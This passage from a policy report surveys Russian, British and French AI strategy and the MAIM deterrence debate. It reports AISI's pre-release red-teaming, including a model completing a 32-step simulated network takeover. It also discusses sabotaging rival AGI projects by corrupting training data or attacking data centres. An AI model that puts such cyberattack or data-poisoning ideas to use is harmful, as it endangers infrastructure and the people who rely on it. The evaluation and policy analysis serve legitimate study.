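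The headquarters is a presidential commission, which Putin created on 26 February 2026. Deputy prime minister Dmitry Grigorenko and Maxim Oreshkin of the presidential staff co-chair it. RBC's *Путин создал комиссию по вопросам развития технологий ИИ* lists among its members the defence minister, Andrei Belousov, the head of the FSB security service, Alexander Bortnikov, and the head of Sberbank, German Gref. Its tasks include using AI for defence and security. Regional leaders had to set up similar commissions, according to Infobae's *Putin nombró al jefe del FSB, al ministro de Defensa* (2026).

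The commission held its second meeting in July. In November Putin proposed extending the strategy to 2036, and he added another deputy prime minister, Dmitry Chernyshenko, to the commission. Because Gref and the security chiefs are both members, Putin would not need a new law to direct Sberbank, Russia's main AI developer, but he could not use the commission to obtain the chips that Sberbank lacks.

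### Chips, people and test results

Before 2022 Sberbank and Yandex built their supercomputers from imported parts, including Nvidia processors, and Sberbank rented extra capacity from Microsoft, according to T-invariant's *“Sovereign” Means Military* (2025). Yandex's largest publicly known machine, from 2021, has 1,592 Nvidia A100 chips. After the invasion of Ukraine, the United States banned sales of advanced chips to Russia, and Taiwan, South Korea and Japan also imposed controls. Russia cannot make replacements because Mikron, its main chip factory, can at best use a 90-nanometre process, which Intel introduced in about 2004.

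The 2024 strategy aims for national supercomputing capacity of at least one exaflop, or 10¹⁸ operations a second, by 2030, up from 0.073 in 2022. At the speed an H100 reaches in AI training, the target could mean as few as 1,000 of these chips. If it refers to the high-precision arithmetic of traditional supercomputing, in which an H100 manages about 6.7 × 10¹³, the number is larger:

10¹⁸ ÷ (6.7 × 10¹³) ≈ 15,000 chips

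In 2024 Elon Musk's company xAI ran 100,000 H100s in one data centre.

Sanctions have made chips harder for Russia to get but have not stopped the supply. China and Hong Kong provided about 22% of Russia's imported graphics processors and other advanced parts in 2021 and 92% in 2024, according to a Wall Street Journal analysis in To Vima's *Putin wanted AI supremacy*. Some were probably Western chips resold by middlemen. The Ukrainian outlet UNITED24 Media reports that T-invariant, a Russian exile outlet, found that a supercomputer worth at least $37.4 million contained Nvidia parts bought through a Chinese intermediary under an invented brand name, "SOLAR PEAK". VTB, the state bank that finances the project, began using Chinese processors in March 2026. Purchases like these can equip a university or a bank, but nobody has shown that they could supply a frontier training run.

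Russia has also lost many of the people it would need. The digital minister, Maksut Shadayev, said in December 2022 that about 100,000 IT specialists, a tenth of the industry's workforce, had left the country that year and not returned. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) says the most successful Russian technology businesses now operate abroad. It cites Nebius, which Yandex's founder Arkady Volozh set up in the Netherlands and which has a multi-billion-dollar contract to supply Microsoft with AI computing power.

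The most favourable comparisons of Russian models with foreign ones come from Sberbank. Its first deputy chief executive, Alexander Vedyakhin, claimed that GigaChat 2 Max rivals ChatGPT 4.0 and that a preview of GigaChat Ultra matches ChatGPT 5.0, according to a summary by AllMind. He also said that sanctions were widening Russia's gap with the United States and China. Stanford University's *AI Index* for 2025 counted 40 notable models from the United States in 2024, 15 from China, three from France and none from Russia. The count does not measure quality, but it makes Vedyakhin's claim of parity hard to accept without independent results.

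### Where the military money goes

The 2026 budget set aside about 12.9 trillion roubles for national defence, roughly 1,400 times the amount for the federal AI project. The share of the defence budget spent on AI is secret. The defence ministry announced in August 2022 that it had created a department to develop AI for weapons, but little about the department's work is public. In late 2025 Putin told Defence Minister Andrei Belousov to report on further ways to use AI in defence.

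The Advanced Research Foundation, which the state created in 2012 on the model of DARPA, funds riskier projects. Its best-known product is Marker, a ground robot that can carry weapons. Dmitry Rogozin, a former deputy prime minister, took several to eastern Ukraine in early 2023 and promised that they would destroy Western tanks, but there is no good evidence that they did.

Drones have mattered far more. Putin said that Russian forces received more than 1.5 million of them in 2024. Most need a human pilot, but in June 2025 Ukrainian military intelligence described a Russian attack drone, the V2U, that can search for and choose targets by itself. It reportedly runs on a small Nvidia Jetson processor inside a Chinese computer. Ukraine may be biased as Russia's enemy, but it has captured enough Russian drones to know what is in them.

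A small processor of this kind costs hundreds of dollars and is easy to smuggle, and engineers can adapt an existing vision model to run on it without a large data centre. Russia can therefore still build the sort of AI that is useful in the war, despite sanctions. A general who needs better drones this year has little reason to give up funding for an AGI project that might take a decade.

### What a state that is behind could do

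The Russian government has published no plan for keeping a rival from reaching AGI first, so its options must be inferred from what Russian agencies have done for other purposes.

Espionage looks like Russia's most attractive option. In late 2023 hackers from Russia's foreign intelligence service broke into Microsoft's corporate email, and the company later said they had also reached some of its source code. There is no public evidence that Russia has stolen a frontier model's weights, but the same service would be an obvious choice to attempt it. Unlike the bomb design that Soviet spies stole, a model needs only chips to run, and Russia could probably run some copies on the chips it has. It could not run the huge numbers that might be needed to automate research, so a theft would help Russian hackers or weapons designers narrow the gap with their rivals, but it would not put Russia in the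 lead.

Using Chinese models is cheaper and carries no risk of retaliation. Russian companies already do it, and at the start of 2025 Putin ordered the government and Sberbank to work with China on AI research. This creates a new dependence on China. In November, Putin warned against a situation in which someone abroad presses a button "and everything stops working". Beijing cannot switch off models Russians have already downloaded, but it could stop releasing new ones or hold back chips, which its own labs are short of. If a Chinese lab were about to win the race, Moscow would probably bargain for access, because attacking its main supplier would leave Russia worse off.

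An American project would be a more likely target for disruption. Russian military hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 Ukrainian customers in December 2015. Their 2017 NotPetya malware did around $10 billion of damage worldwide, by the White House's estimate. Data centres depend on power grids and cooling systems that may be easier to attack than the model itself. It is an inference that Russia would try this, and NotPetya is also a reason for caution, because it spread to Russian companies. An attack might delay one American lab while the others carried on.

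Russia could also threaten to use nuclear weapons. Its published doctrine, last revised in November 2024, allows nuclear use if an enemy disrupts state or military sites on which its nuclear response depends. An AI-assisted cyberattack on the command system could meet that condition, but a rival's lead in AI does not, and a threat to start a nuclear war over a training run would be hard to believe. A more plausible response is to ensure that enough weapons survive whatever a superior AI might help an enemy do. Russia was already developing such weapons to get past American missile defences. In October 2025, Putin announced successful tests of two of them, the nuclear-powered cruise missile Burevestnik and the nuclear-powered underwater drone Poseidon.

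### Perimeter

Soviet engineers built Perimeter, often called the "dead hand", so that the country could retaliate even if a first strike killed its leaders. They tested it in November 1984, and it entered service the following year. According to people who worked on it, it was meant to operate roughly as follows:

1. In a crisis, the leadership or the General Staff activates the system.
2. Sensors look for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, such as flashes, radiation and shocks in the ground.
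3. The system checks whether its links to the General Staff still work. If they do, it waits.
4. If the sensors detect explosions and the links are dead, authority to launch passes to a few duty officers in a deep bunker.
5. The officers launch command rockets, which carry radio transmitters instead of warheads. As they fly over the country, they broadcast launch orders to the surviving missiles.

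Most of this comes from former insiders. Bruce Blair, an American scholar and former missile officer, made the system widely known in 1993, and Valery Yarynich, a Soviet colonel who had worked on it, later described it in a book. In *The Dead Hand* (2009), the journalist David Hoffman reports that Soviet planners considered and rejected a fully automatic version with no officers in the bunker.

Russian officials have confirmed much less. Sergei Karakaev, who commands the missile forces, said in 2011 that Perimeter existed and was on duty. Viktor Yesin, a former chief of staff of those forces, said in 2018 that it had been improved, but warned that few missiles might be left for it to launch after a first strike. In July 2025 former president Dmitry Medvedev alluded to the "dead hand" during a quarrel with Donald Trump, who responded by announcing that he had moved two submarines. None of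 the three Russians explained how the present version works or whether it uses AI.

Rendall and colleagues cite Perimeter as a precedent for automating launch decisions, and suggest that automation might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground. If Yarynich and Hoffman are right, the precedent is only partial, because machines judged whether an attack had happened but people made the final decision. Yarynich thought Perimeter made a mistaken launch less likely, because a leader with a doubtful warning of attack could switch it on and wait, knowing that retaliation would follow if the warning proved true.

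That reassurance holds only if the command rockets and enough missiles survive. If Russia's leaders came to believe that American AI could find their mobile launchers or disable the rockets' transmitters, waiting would seem more dangerous. They might then plan to launch on the first warning, or remove the officers from the process to save time. There is no public evidence that they have done either.

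## How Britain and France back and use AI companies

Britain and France, like Russia, have no frontier lab of their own. But as American allies they can buy Nvidia's chips and use American models, and they would lose a great deal if the US government withdrew that access. Britain tests the models that American companies build and hopes to gain influence from what it learns. France backs a national company, Mistral AI, and has made its own armed forces a customer.

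### The sale of DeepMind

Britain once had the kind of company France is now trying to build. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010, and Google bought it in January 2014 for a reported £400 million. In 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo program beat one of the world's best Go players. In 2024 Hassabis shared a Nobel prize for AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins.

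Ian Hogarth, a British technology investor, discussed the sale of DeepMind in a 2018 essay called *AI Nationalism*. He predicted that as AI gained economic and military importance, governments would favour their own companies, restrict foreign takeovers and limit the movement of talented researchers. He also asked whether Britain would have gained more if DeepMind had stayed independent. The company sold for a sum that a frontier lab now spends in days or weeks. Many of its researchers still work in London, but Britain gave up control to Alphabet, which owns the models, decides who may use them and supplies the computers.

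An independent DeepMind might never have reached the frontier, however. After the sale, it lost hundreds of millions of pounds a year, and in 2019 Alphabet wrote off £1.1 billion of its debts. Probably no British investor or ministry would have done the same. Ministers now have more power over such sales. Under the National Security and Investment Act 2021, anyone who wants to buy more than 25% of a British company in certain sensitive fields, including AI, must notify the government, which can block the deal. But the act cannot stop researchers from leaving for a foreign lab.

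Hogarth now chairs the AI Security Institute (AISI), which gives Britain some of the knowledge of frontier models that it might have had if DeepMind had remained a British-owned company.

### What the AI Security Institute does

The British government set up the AI Security Institute (AISI) in 2023 as a research organization inside its science and technology department. AISI cannot license or ban a model. It says it has £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff and priority access to over £1.5 billion of public computing. Its budget is small compared with a frontier lab's but large for a government testing body. The American equivalent, CAISI, gets about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth as much, according to Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). In October 2026 the British government promised AISI another £120 million, according to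 The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

Several of the institute's leaders have worked for the companies it tests. Jade Leung, its chief technology officer, previously led the governance team at OpenAI and now also advises the prime minister on AI. Leaders with this background know what to ask a lab, but they may share its assumptions.

AISI has close ties to British intelligence too. Adam Beaumont, its interim director in the first half of 2026, had been chief AI officer of GCHQ, the British counterpart of the NSA. By November the institute had two directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, who signed the *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026). AISI also works with the National Cyber Security Centre, a part of GCHQ, on advice for network defenders.

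Companies give AISI their models before release voluntarily, as no British law requires it. At a summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, leading labs accepted that governments should test models before launch, but Politico reported in April 2024 that most of the big developers had not yet let the institute do so. Access has improved since. AISI helped Anthropic attack Fable 5's safeguards before launch, and it received Mythos Preview early, according to Stephenson Harwood's *That Mythos moment*. The law firm notes that AISI has run the same cyber tests since 2023, so it can compare each new model with earlier ones. Labs also benefit, because their claims are more convincing when a government body confirms them.

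### A simulated attack in 32 steps

One of those tests is The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company's network. The model must complete 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely. AISI estimates that people would need about 20 hours to do this. Shorter tests measure single skills, but a real attacker has to carry out dozens of steps in the right order on many machines.

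In April 2026, the AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Mythos Preview ten attempts at the attack, each with a budget of 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos was the first model to finish the whole attack, which it did three times, and that it completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos also solved 73% of a set of expert-level puzzles in which a model must break into a system to find a hidden marker. No model had solved any puzzles at that level before April 2025.

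The simulated network was easier to attack than many real ones because no staff or software defended it, and the model faced no penalty for actions that would normally set off an alarm. AISI therefore concluded that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had got inside, but that its ability against a strong defence was still unknown. Mythos failed a second test, Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on industrial control systems. It got stuck on the network's ordinary computers, so the failure is weak evidence about its skill with industrial equipment.

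A month later, a newer version of Mythos completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten (Shah 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). The sample is small, so the rise from three to six completions on The Last Ones may be due to chance. By a standard statistical test, two equally good versions would differ by at least that much about 37% of the time.

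The trend across many models is more reliable. In November 2025 AISI estimated that AI's cyber abilities were doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had shortened its estimate to 4.7 months. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded even the faster trend. AISI did not know whether this was a lasting change or a single jump.

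### British money and American suppliers

Britain also invests in its own AI companies. In 2025 the government set up a Sovereign AI unit, with up to £500 million, to back them and to give researchers data and computing power. One early project, OpenBind, produces data on how drugs attach to proteins. The government has also promised to spend up to £100 million as the first customer for new British AI chips. The October 2026 budget added £60 million for investment in companies that use AI in robotics, autonomous systems and manufacturing, and another £60 million for research and procurement contracts, according to UA.News' *UK announces £600 million to counter AI threats*. TechRadar's *The UK government wants to invest £100 million in a ‘world first’* reports that the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, justified such spending on grounds of national security and industrial strength. But the Sovereign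 AI unit's budget is about a fifth of what Mistral raised in September 2026 alone, so it could not pay for a frontier lab.

The country's largest public AI computer, Isambard-AI in Bristol, has 5,448 Nvidia chips, each with a processor roughly as powerful as an H100. One H100 can perform about 3.5 × 10²¹ operations in a 100-day training run, so the whole machine could perform:

5,448 × 3.5 × 10²¹ ≈ 1.9 × 10²⁵ operations

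Training a model with about as much computing as OpenAI used for GPT-4, released in 2023, would occupy Britain's entire Isambard supercomputer for more than three months. The government cancelled plans for a larger machine in Edinburgh in 2024, revived them a year later, and aims to expand public AI computing twentyfold by 2030.

Britain relies on American companies for frontier models. In 2025 it signed cooperation agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, but none of the agreements obliges a company to hand over a model. During President Trump's state visit that September, American technology companies promised to invest £31 billion in Britain, including £22 billion from Microsoft. Three months later, trade disputes led Washington to suspend the technology agreement that accompanied the visit.

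In October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic offered a new AI Biosecurity Lab up to £200 million in credits for using their models, according to Eastern Eye's *UK to spend £100m on AI biosecurity lab amid rising threat concerns*. The maximum face value of the credits is twice the £100 million the government is spending on the lab, but the companies set the prices of their own models.

The Ministry of Defence depends on American suppliers too. Its 2025 strategic review promised more than £1 billion for a Digital Targeting Web to connect sensors, AI software and weapons by 2027. That December, without holding a competition, the ministry gave Palantir, the American company behind Maven, a contract worth about £240 million. The ministry's total spending on AI is hard to establish because it usually buys AI as part of larger programmes.

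### Mistral and its public shareholders

Arthur Mensch, who had worked at DeepMind, founded Mistral in Paris in 2023 with Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix, two researchers from Meta. Bpifrance, the state investment bank, was one of Mistral's first backers.

President Emmanuel Macron has personally helped Mistral. In 2025 Jensen Huang of Nvidia told him that Mistral needed the support of France's biggest companies for a joint venture in data centres. Macron asked which ones and offered to call them, according to a report carried by the Armenian outlet Mitk. By the time Nvidia and Mistral announced the venture, the bank BNP Paribas, the telecoms company Orange, the railway operator SNCF and the defence company Thales had expressed interest. Macron's second and last term ends in 2027, and his successor may be less willing to make such calls.

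In September 2026 Mistral raised €3 billion at a valuation of more than €21 billion, nearly double the previous year's, according to The Straits Times' *Mistral AI raises at $31 billion valuation in Samsung-led round* (2026). Samsung led the round. ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-making machines, also took part, having paid €1.3 billion for 11% of Mistral in 2025. Some of the new money was public:

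- The Scaleup Europe Fund, whose backers include the European Commission, helped to lead the round, according to The Paypers' *Mistral raises EUR 3 billion, reaches EUR 21 billion valuation*.
- The Grand Duchy of Luxembourg became a shareholder, as Mint's *Mistral’s €3 billion open AI bet* notes.

The French state indirectly owns part of Mistral through Bpifrance. Macron has so far influenced the company more by finding it customers than by using the state's rights as a shareholder.

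OpenAI raised $110 billion in March 2026, about thirty times as much as Mistral did in September. Mistral's finance chief, Johan Bergqvist, told AFP that the company needs less capital because it builds models more cheaply. He described Mistral as a mixture of Anthropic and Palantir, according to La Gazette France's *IA*. Mistral's models still trail the best American and Chinese ones.

Mensch still has a good reason to keep training Mistral's own models. Mistral could run open Chinese models on its own servers, but he points out that nobody knows when their makers will improve them or whether Beijing will restrict their export. Customers who want better models every year therefore need a supplier that can train its own.

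In June 2026 the French government gave two million public employees an assistant built with Mistral. A further agreement, worth €6 million over 2026 and 2027, puts Mistral engineers inside ministries to work on cyber defence, fraud and large backlogs of court cases, according to KultureGeek's *La France renforce son accord avec Mistral pour l'IA dans les ministères*. The agreement is not exclusive. It is small for a company with annual revenue approaching €1 billion, but it gives other European governments an example to follow.

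### The French armed forces as a customer

France's armed forces ministry created its AI agency, AMIAD, on 1 May 2024. According to the ministry, the agency's director reports to a committee chaired by the minister that includes the chief of the defence staff and the head of the arms procurement agency. France allotted €130 million to defence AI in its 2024 budget and planned to double that sum by 2030, when the current military spending law ends.

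AMIAD signed a memorandum with Mistral in March 2025 and a three-year framework agreement that December. The ministry has not disclosed the agreement's value. Army Recognition's *France Deploys Mistral AI Across Military to Accelerate Operational Decision-Making* explains that the armed forces can run the models on their own servers, so secret documents can stay under French control. The agreement also covers the navy's mapping service, the national aerospace laboratory and the Atomic Energy Commission, which built France's first nuclear bomb.

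Most of the early uses are probably office work. Army Recognition infers from the products Mistral sells that officers will use the models to summarize reports, translate manuals and search maintenance records. Thierry (2026), in *« Un véritable changement de paradigme »*, reports more specific uses, including drafting arms contracts, planning naval missions and the Pendragon robot unit. AMIAD and Mistral are also researching robotics and software small enough to run inside military equipment.

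The ministry uses Asgard, which it calls Europe's most powerful classified supercomputer for AI, for secret work that needs more computing power. The ministry chose Orange and the American company Hewlett Packard Enterprise to supply it, and it runs on Nvidia processors. Nobody abroad can easily switch Asgard off, but France would need more imported chips to expand or replace it.

France now has an agency, a secure computer and a contract that lets the services use Mistral's products. It has been less successful at building AI into the way its forces fight. La Lettre's *How France's military AI programme came unstuck in Brussels* (2026) reports that Arcadia, a command system that involves Mistral, Thales and the engine maker Safran, failed to win European funding in October 2026 because it looked too French. La Lettre's *French military toughens procurement rules to speed shift to AI* (2026)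 reports that the arms procurement agency is rewriting its contract terms to make manufacturers build systems that accept software from AMIAD and start-ups. Until manufacturers do so, the armed forces may own a good model that they can't connect to their weapons or sensors.

### The €109 billion in pledges

At an AI summit in Paris in February 2025, Macron announced €109 billion of investment in French AI. Nearly all of it was money that private and foreign investors said they planned to spend over several years. The United Arab Emirates accounted for €30 billion to €50 billion, and the Canadian investor Brookfield for €20 billion. In May 2025 the Emirati fund MGX, Bpifrance, Mistral and Nvidia announced a data-centre campus near Paris with a planned capacity of 1.4 gigawatts, about as much as a large nuclear reactor produces. They expected it to start operating in 2028.

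Only a small part of this can have been built by late 2026. Some of the clearest evidence of progress comes from Mistral, which has put €4 billion into data centres in France and elsewhere in Europe and wants one gigawatt of capacity by 2030. It also borrowed $830 million for a project outside Paris that will use Nvidia chips, and committed €1.2 billion to one in Sweden. Microsoft has signed a contract worth several billion dollars to use Mistral's data centres. According to La Gazette France, this undermines the company's talk of sovereignty, but the contract helps Mistral pay for capacity that it could not afford to leave idle.

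In a crisis, France might be able to take over that capacity. A 2023 reform lets the French cabinet requisition goods and services, with compensation, when a threat endangers activities essential to the nation. Britain's Civil Contingencies Act 2004 similarly allows emergency regulations to requisition property. Either government could take over a data centre on its soil, but that alone would not give it an American lab's model weights, which the lab could keep elsewhere.

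### If Washington restricted access

| | Britain | France |
|---|---|---|
| Main public money | £66 million a year for AISI; up to £500 million for the Sovereign AI unit | €130 million for defence AI in 2024, due to double by 2030; a stake in Mistral through Bpifrance |
| Frontier models | Early access, by agreement with American labs | Commercial access to American models; Mistral's own are weaker |
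| Chips and clouds | Nvidia chips; American companies supply much of the cloud and defence software | Nvidia chips; Mistral owns some data centres and rents capacity to Microsoft |
| If the United States cut off its models | Could fall back on open models from other countries | Could keep using Mistral's models and train new ones on the chips it has |

Both countries have already faced such a cut-off. As Anthropic described it, the Fable directive of June 2026 made no exception for citizens of allied countries, so it appeared to cover AISI's testers. It is unclear whether they kept any access while it was in force. Britain had faced a longer cut-off in 1946, when Congress ended atomic cooperation.

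France would be better off at first. The ministry's copies of Mistral's models would keep working, and Mistral's engineers could keep adapting them. The advantage would shrink if Washington also blocked chip sales. In January 2025 President Biden issued a rule limiting how many advanced AI chips most countries could buy. Britain and France were among eighteen partners exempted, and Trump withdrew the rule in May before it took effect. A future president could write a similar rule with fewer exemptions. Mistral would then have to train on ageing processors while American labs moved to better ones.

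### Can testing and regulation make up for a lack of compute?

Britain's best argument is that it knows things about frontier models that few other governments know. AISI's warnings reach the prime minister directly. On 30 November 2026 Andy Burnham told Parliament that the institute believed, "though remain highly uncertain", that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it. The institute also found no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. Two days earlier Burnham had questioned Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis about their research. Britain has no frontier lab, so without AISI he might not have known what to ask.

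AISI's knowledge also makes Britain useful to other governments. Burnham has offered them AISI's help. He also wants the G20, the group of large economies that Britain will chair in 2027, to agree a "Manchester Compact" that includes independent checks on developers. AISI is to publish proposed standards before the G20 meets in Miami, according to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026). AISI already works with similar institutes abroad and runs a £27 million research programme, partly funded by outside partners, on making AI behave as its developers intend. If several governments adopted AISI's tests, American labs would have a commercial reason to pass them.

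France can also use regulation, because it belongs to the European Union. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine makers of general-purpose AI models up to 3% of their worldwide turnover for breaking the EU's AI Act. An American company might accept rules it dislikes to keep its European customers. But in late 2023 France joined Germany and Italy in trying to replace binding rules on such models with codes of conduct, partly to protect firms like Mistral. Gleb Papyshev and Keith Jin Deng Chan modelled the EU's choices in a 2026 article and conclude that strict rules serve the EU's interests only while foreign companies' technological lead is moderate. If American models were far better than European ones, Europe would suffer more from losing them.

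The opposing argument is that states without much compute remain customers, however much they know. AISI depends on the goodwill of the labs and of Washington, and Trump rejects the international guardrails that Burnham wants. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, describes AISI as "treading a delicate path" as calls for regulation grow. If Britain gave AISI the power to punish labs, the labs might voluntarily share less with it, although a legal duty to hand over models could partly make up for that. France has more independence, but it relies partly on American chips and would have to accept lower quality if it used Mistral alone.

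The evidence suggests that AISI and the EU have limited influence over American labs. AISI can discover a danger that a lab has missed, and the EU can change what companies sell in Europe, but neither can make an American lab slow its research or share a decisive advance. Both have less influence over a model that a lab keeps for its own research, because AISI would see it only by invitation and the EU's rules mainly cover models that companies put on the European market.

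## Deterring a rival's AGI project by threatening sabotage

In March 2025 Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI, published *Superintelligence Strategy*. They argued that no state would try to gain dominance through AI if it expected its rivals to disable the project. They named this condition Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, in which two nuclear powers hold back because neither could attack without suffering a devastating reply. American officials kept their 1963–64 plans against China's nuclear sites secret, but MAIM works only if the rival knows about the threat and believes it.

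### How the threat would work

The case starts with what a rival stands to lose. A state that built a superintelligence and controlled it could dominate everyone else. A state that built one and lost control of it would endanger everyone else too, including countries that took no part in the race. In both cases its rivals would have a reason to interfere before the project finished. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang arrange the means in order of severity:

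1. Spies find out what the project is doing, where its computers are and who works on it.
2. Insiders or hackers secretly damage the work, for instance by corrupting training data so that the finished model disappoints.
3. Open cyberattacks knock out the cooling or power supply of data centres.
4. Missiles or bombs destroy the data centres.
5. The attacker threatens targets that have nothing to do with AI.

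According to the paper, missiles would probably be unnecessary because hackers could do enough damage. Each great power can reach its rival's data centres in at least one of these ways, so each should expect to lose its project if it tries to pull far ahead, and should therefore prefer to advance slowly. The paper described the great powers as already close to this position. To keep it stable, governments would tell one another in advance how they would respond to a threatening project. They would also build data centres away from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people.

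Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) answered Hendrycks's critics that September in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. They still expect a superpower to threaten sabotage before it lets a rival turn an AI lead into an insurmountable advantage. They say the urge to sabotage will arise anyway, and that governments can turn it into deterrence with the right stabilizing measures. This is a more modest claim than the name MAIM (Mutual Assured AI Malfunction) implies, because deterrence is not assured until those measures exist.

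The argument could fail at several points. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, breaks it into three claims: China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone developed superintelligence, China would use sabotage to prevent that, and the United States would back down to avoid a world war. If each claim had a 70% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance of all three being true would be about 34% (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.34). The paper separates this prediction from a recommendation that the two countries raise their capabilities slowly and together under the threat of sabotage. Someone could accept the prediction and still think the recommendation reckless.

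### When sabotage pays

A rival has to weigh the danger of leaving the project alone against the danger of attacking it. Sabotage pays when:

chance it works × chance the project would give a decisive advantage × loss if it does > chance of escalation × cost of escalation

The numbers below are invented. They set the loss from a rival's dominance at 100 and the cost of a major war at 200.

| | Exposed project | Protected project |
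|---|---|---|
| Description | One known site, open to hackers | Several hardened sites that only missiles could stop |
| Chance sabotage works | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Chance of a decisive advantage | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Expected gain from sabotage | 0.6 × 0.5 × 100 = 30 | 0.2 × 0.5 × 100 = 10 |
| Chance of escalation | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Expected cost of sabotage | 0.1 × 200 = 20 | 0.3 × 200 = 60 |
| Does it pay? | Yes | No |

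Changing one thing at a time about the exposed project shows how easily the answer flips:

- Spare data centres: if the builder could continue at any of three sites, the attacker would have to disable them all. With a 60% chance at each, independently, it would succeed about 22% of the time, and the expected gain would fall to 10.8.
- Secrecy: if the attacker were only half sure that it had found the right site, the gain would fall to 15. But hidden work is also frightening. If the attacker therefore raised its estimate of a decisive advantage from 50% to 90%, the gain would rise to 27 and sabotage would pay again.
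- Timing: a year's delay achieves little if the decisive stage is still a decade away, or if the project has already passed it. With a 40% chance that the moment was right, the gain would be 12.

Nobody can measure these quantities, so two governments looking at the same project could reach opposite answers.

In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of papers from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania, RAND political scientist Karl Mueller points out that even a tiny chance of success can justify an attack that has almost no downside. If covert tampering carried a 1% risk of escalation, its expected loss would be 2, and a 5% chance of success would be enough to outweigh it (0.05 × 0.5 × 100 = 2.5). By this reasoning, rivals would constantly hack and infiltrate each other's projects but rarely bomb them.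 That would do little to restrain anyone, because a builder can absorb a lot of minor damage and carry on.

### What counts as crossing the line

Wildeford and Oscar Delaney argue in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* that mutual assured destruction depends on a clear red line, since everybody would notice a nuclear attack, and that MAIM has no such line. A large training run may produce an ordinary chatbot or a system that can do AI research by itself, and outsiders may not learn which until much later. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* makes a similar objection, as did Mueller and his RAND colleagues Iskander Rehman and Michael Mazarr soon after the proposal appeared.

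A state that misjudges its rival's progress might act too late or attack a harmless project. The rival could also mistake a power cut or a software fault for sabotage, which is one reason to have crisis channels between Washington and Beijing.

One reply is that AI leaves physical traces. Sarah Kreps, a political scientist who also contributed to the RAND collection, suggests tracking chips, auditing hardware and monitoring data centres' energy use. These methods could reveal a very large training run. But Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, doubts in the same collection that outside signals alone would show whether computing power serves civilian or military purposes. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, both arms control specialists, expect breakthroughs to be fairly visible because companies have strong commercial reasons to publicize them. This is plausible for products on sale,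 but a lab close to automating its own research might keep its best model to itself.

Governments could also define the red line more precisely, but Mueller points out that the rival would then know how far it could safely go. Leaders also dislike committing themselves in advance, and both American and Russian leaders have failed to act on red-line threats in the past decade.

Some writers would tie force to an agreement instead. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, cites a 2023 call by the institute's co-founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, for a moratorium on frontier AI whose members would be willing to bomb a rogue data centre. Any such threat depends on outsiders being able to recognize a dangerous level of progress and interrupt it in time to prevent smarter-than-human AI. Brundage would also allow a coalition to threaten force in extreme cases,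 but only against a state that had broken well-defined safety standards. An agreement would clarify what counts as a violation, and inspectors could look for one. MAIM is appealing because rivals don't have to agree on anything first, but this also means it has no shared definition of a dangerous project.

### How much time sabotage would buy

Wildeford and Delaney also doubt that sabotage would delay a project for long. Past cases give this view some support. The Allied sabotage in Norway took more than a year to cut off a single input. Stuxnet, malware that experts attribute to the United States and Israel, broke about 1,000 centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant in 2009 and 2010, but Iran replaced them and kept adding to its stock of enriched uranium. After Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, Saddam Hussein began a larger, more secret weapons programme.

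An AI project may recover faster than these did, because the lab can store copies of its weights elsewhere and its researchers would still have their knowledge. A defender of MAIM could answer that a short delay is enough when the race is close. If the American lead is six to nine months, setting the leading lab back by a year would erase it. But another American company might then take the lead, so China would have to disrupt all the leading American labs at about the same time.

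China is also more vulnerable than the United States. If American computing capacity is about seven times China's, destroying the same number of chips in each country would eliminate about seven times as large a share of China's total. Export controls would also make China's chips harder to replace. China might still accept an exchange of attacks if it were losing the race. Mueller compares a state in that position to a chess player who may gladly trade a rook for the opponent's queen. A threat to retaliate only against AI projects may therefore fail to deter the losing state, which has the strongest motive to attack.

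Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that if projects became very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, MAIM would depend on the threat of missile strikes alone, which they consider dangerously unstable. Labs are improving their defences anyway, to keep out spies. Hendrycks and his co-authors suggested leaving American AI infrastructure open to attack to reassure rivals. Mueller doubts that this is practical because the infrastructure is so large, has so many spare parts and belongs to several private companies.

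### Attacking a nuclear power

An attack to stop a rival's AI project would be preventive, meaning that the attacker fights now because it expects to be worse off later. In a preemptive attack, the attacker strikes first because the enemy is about to attack. International law may permit a preemptive war but usually forbids a preventive one.

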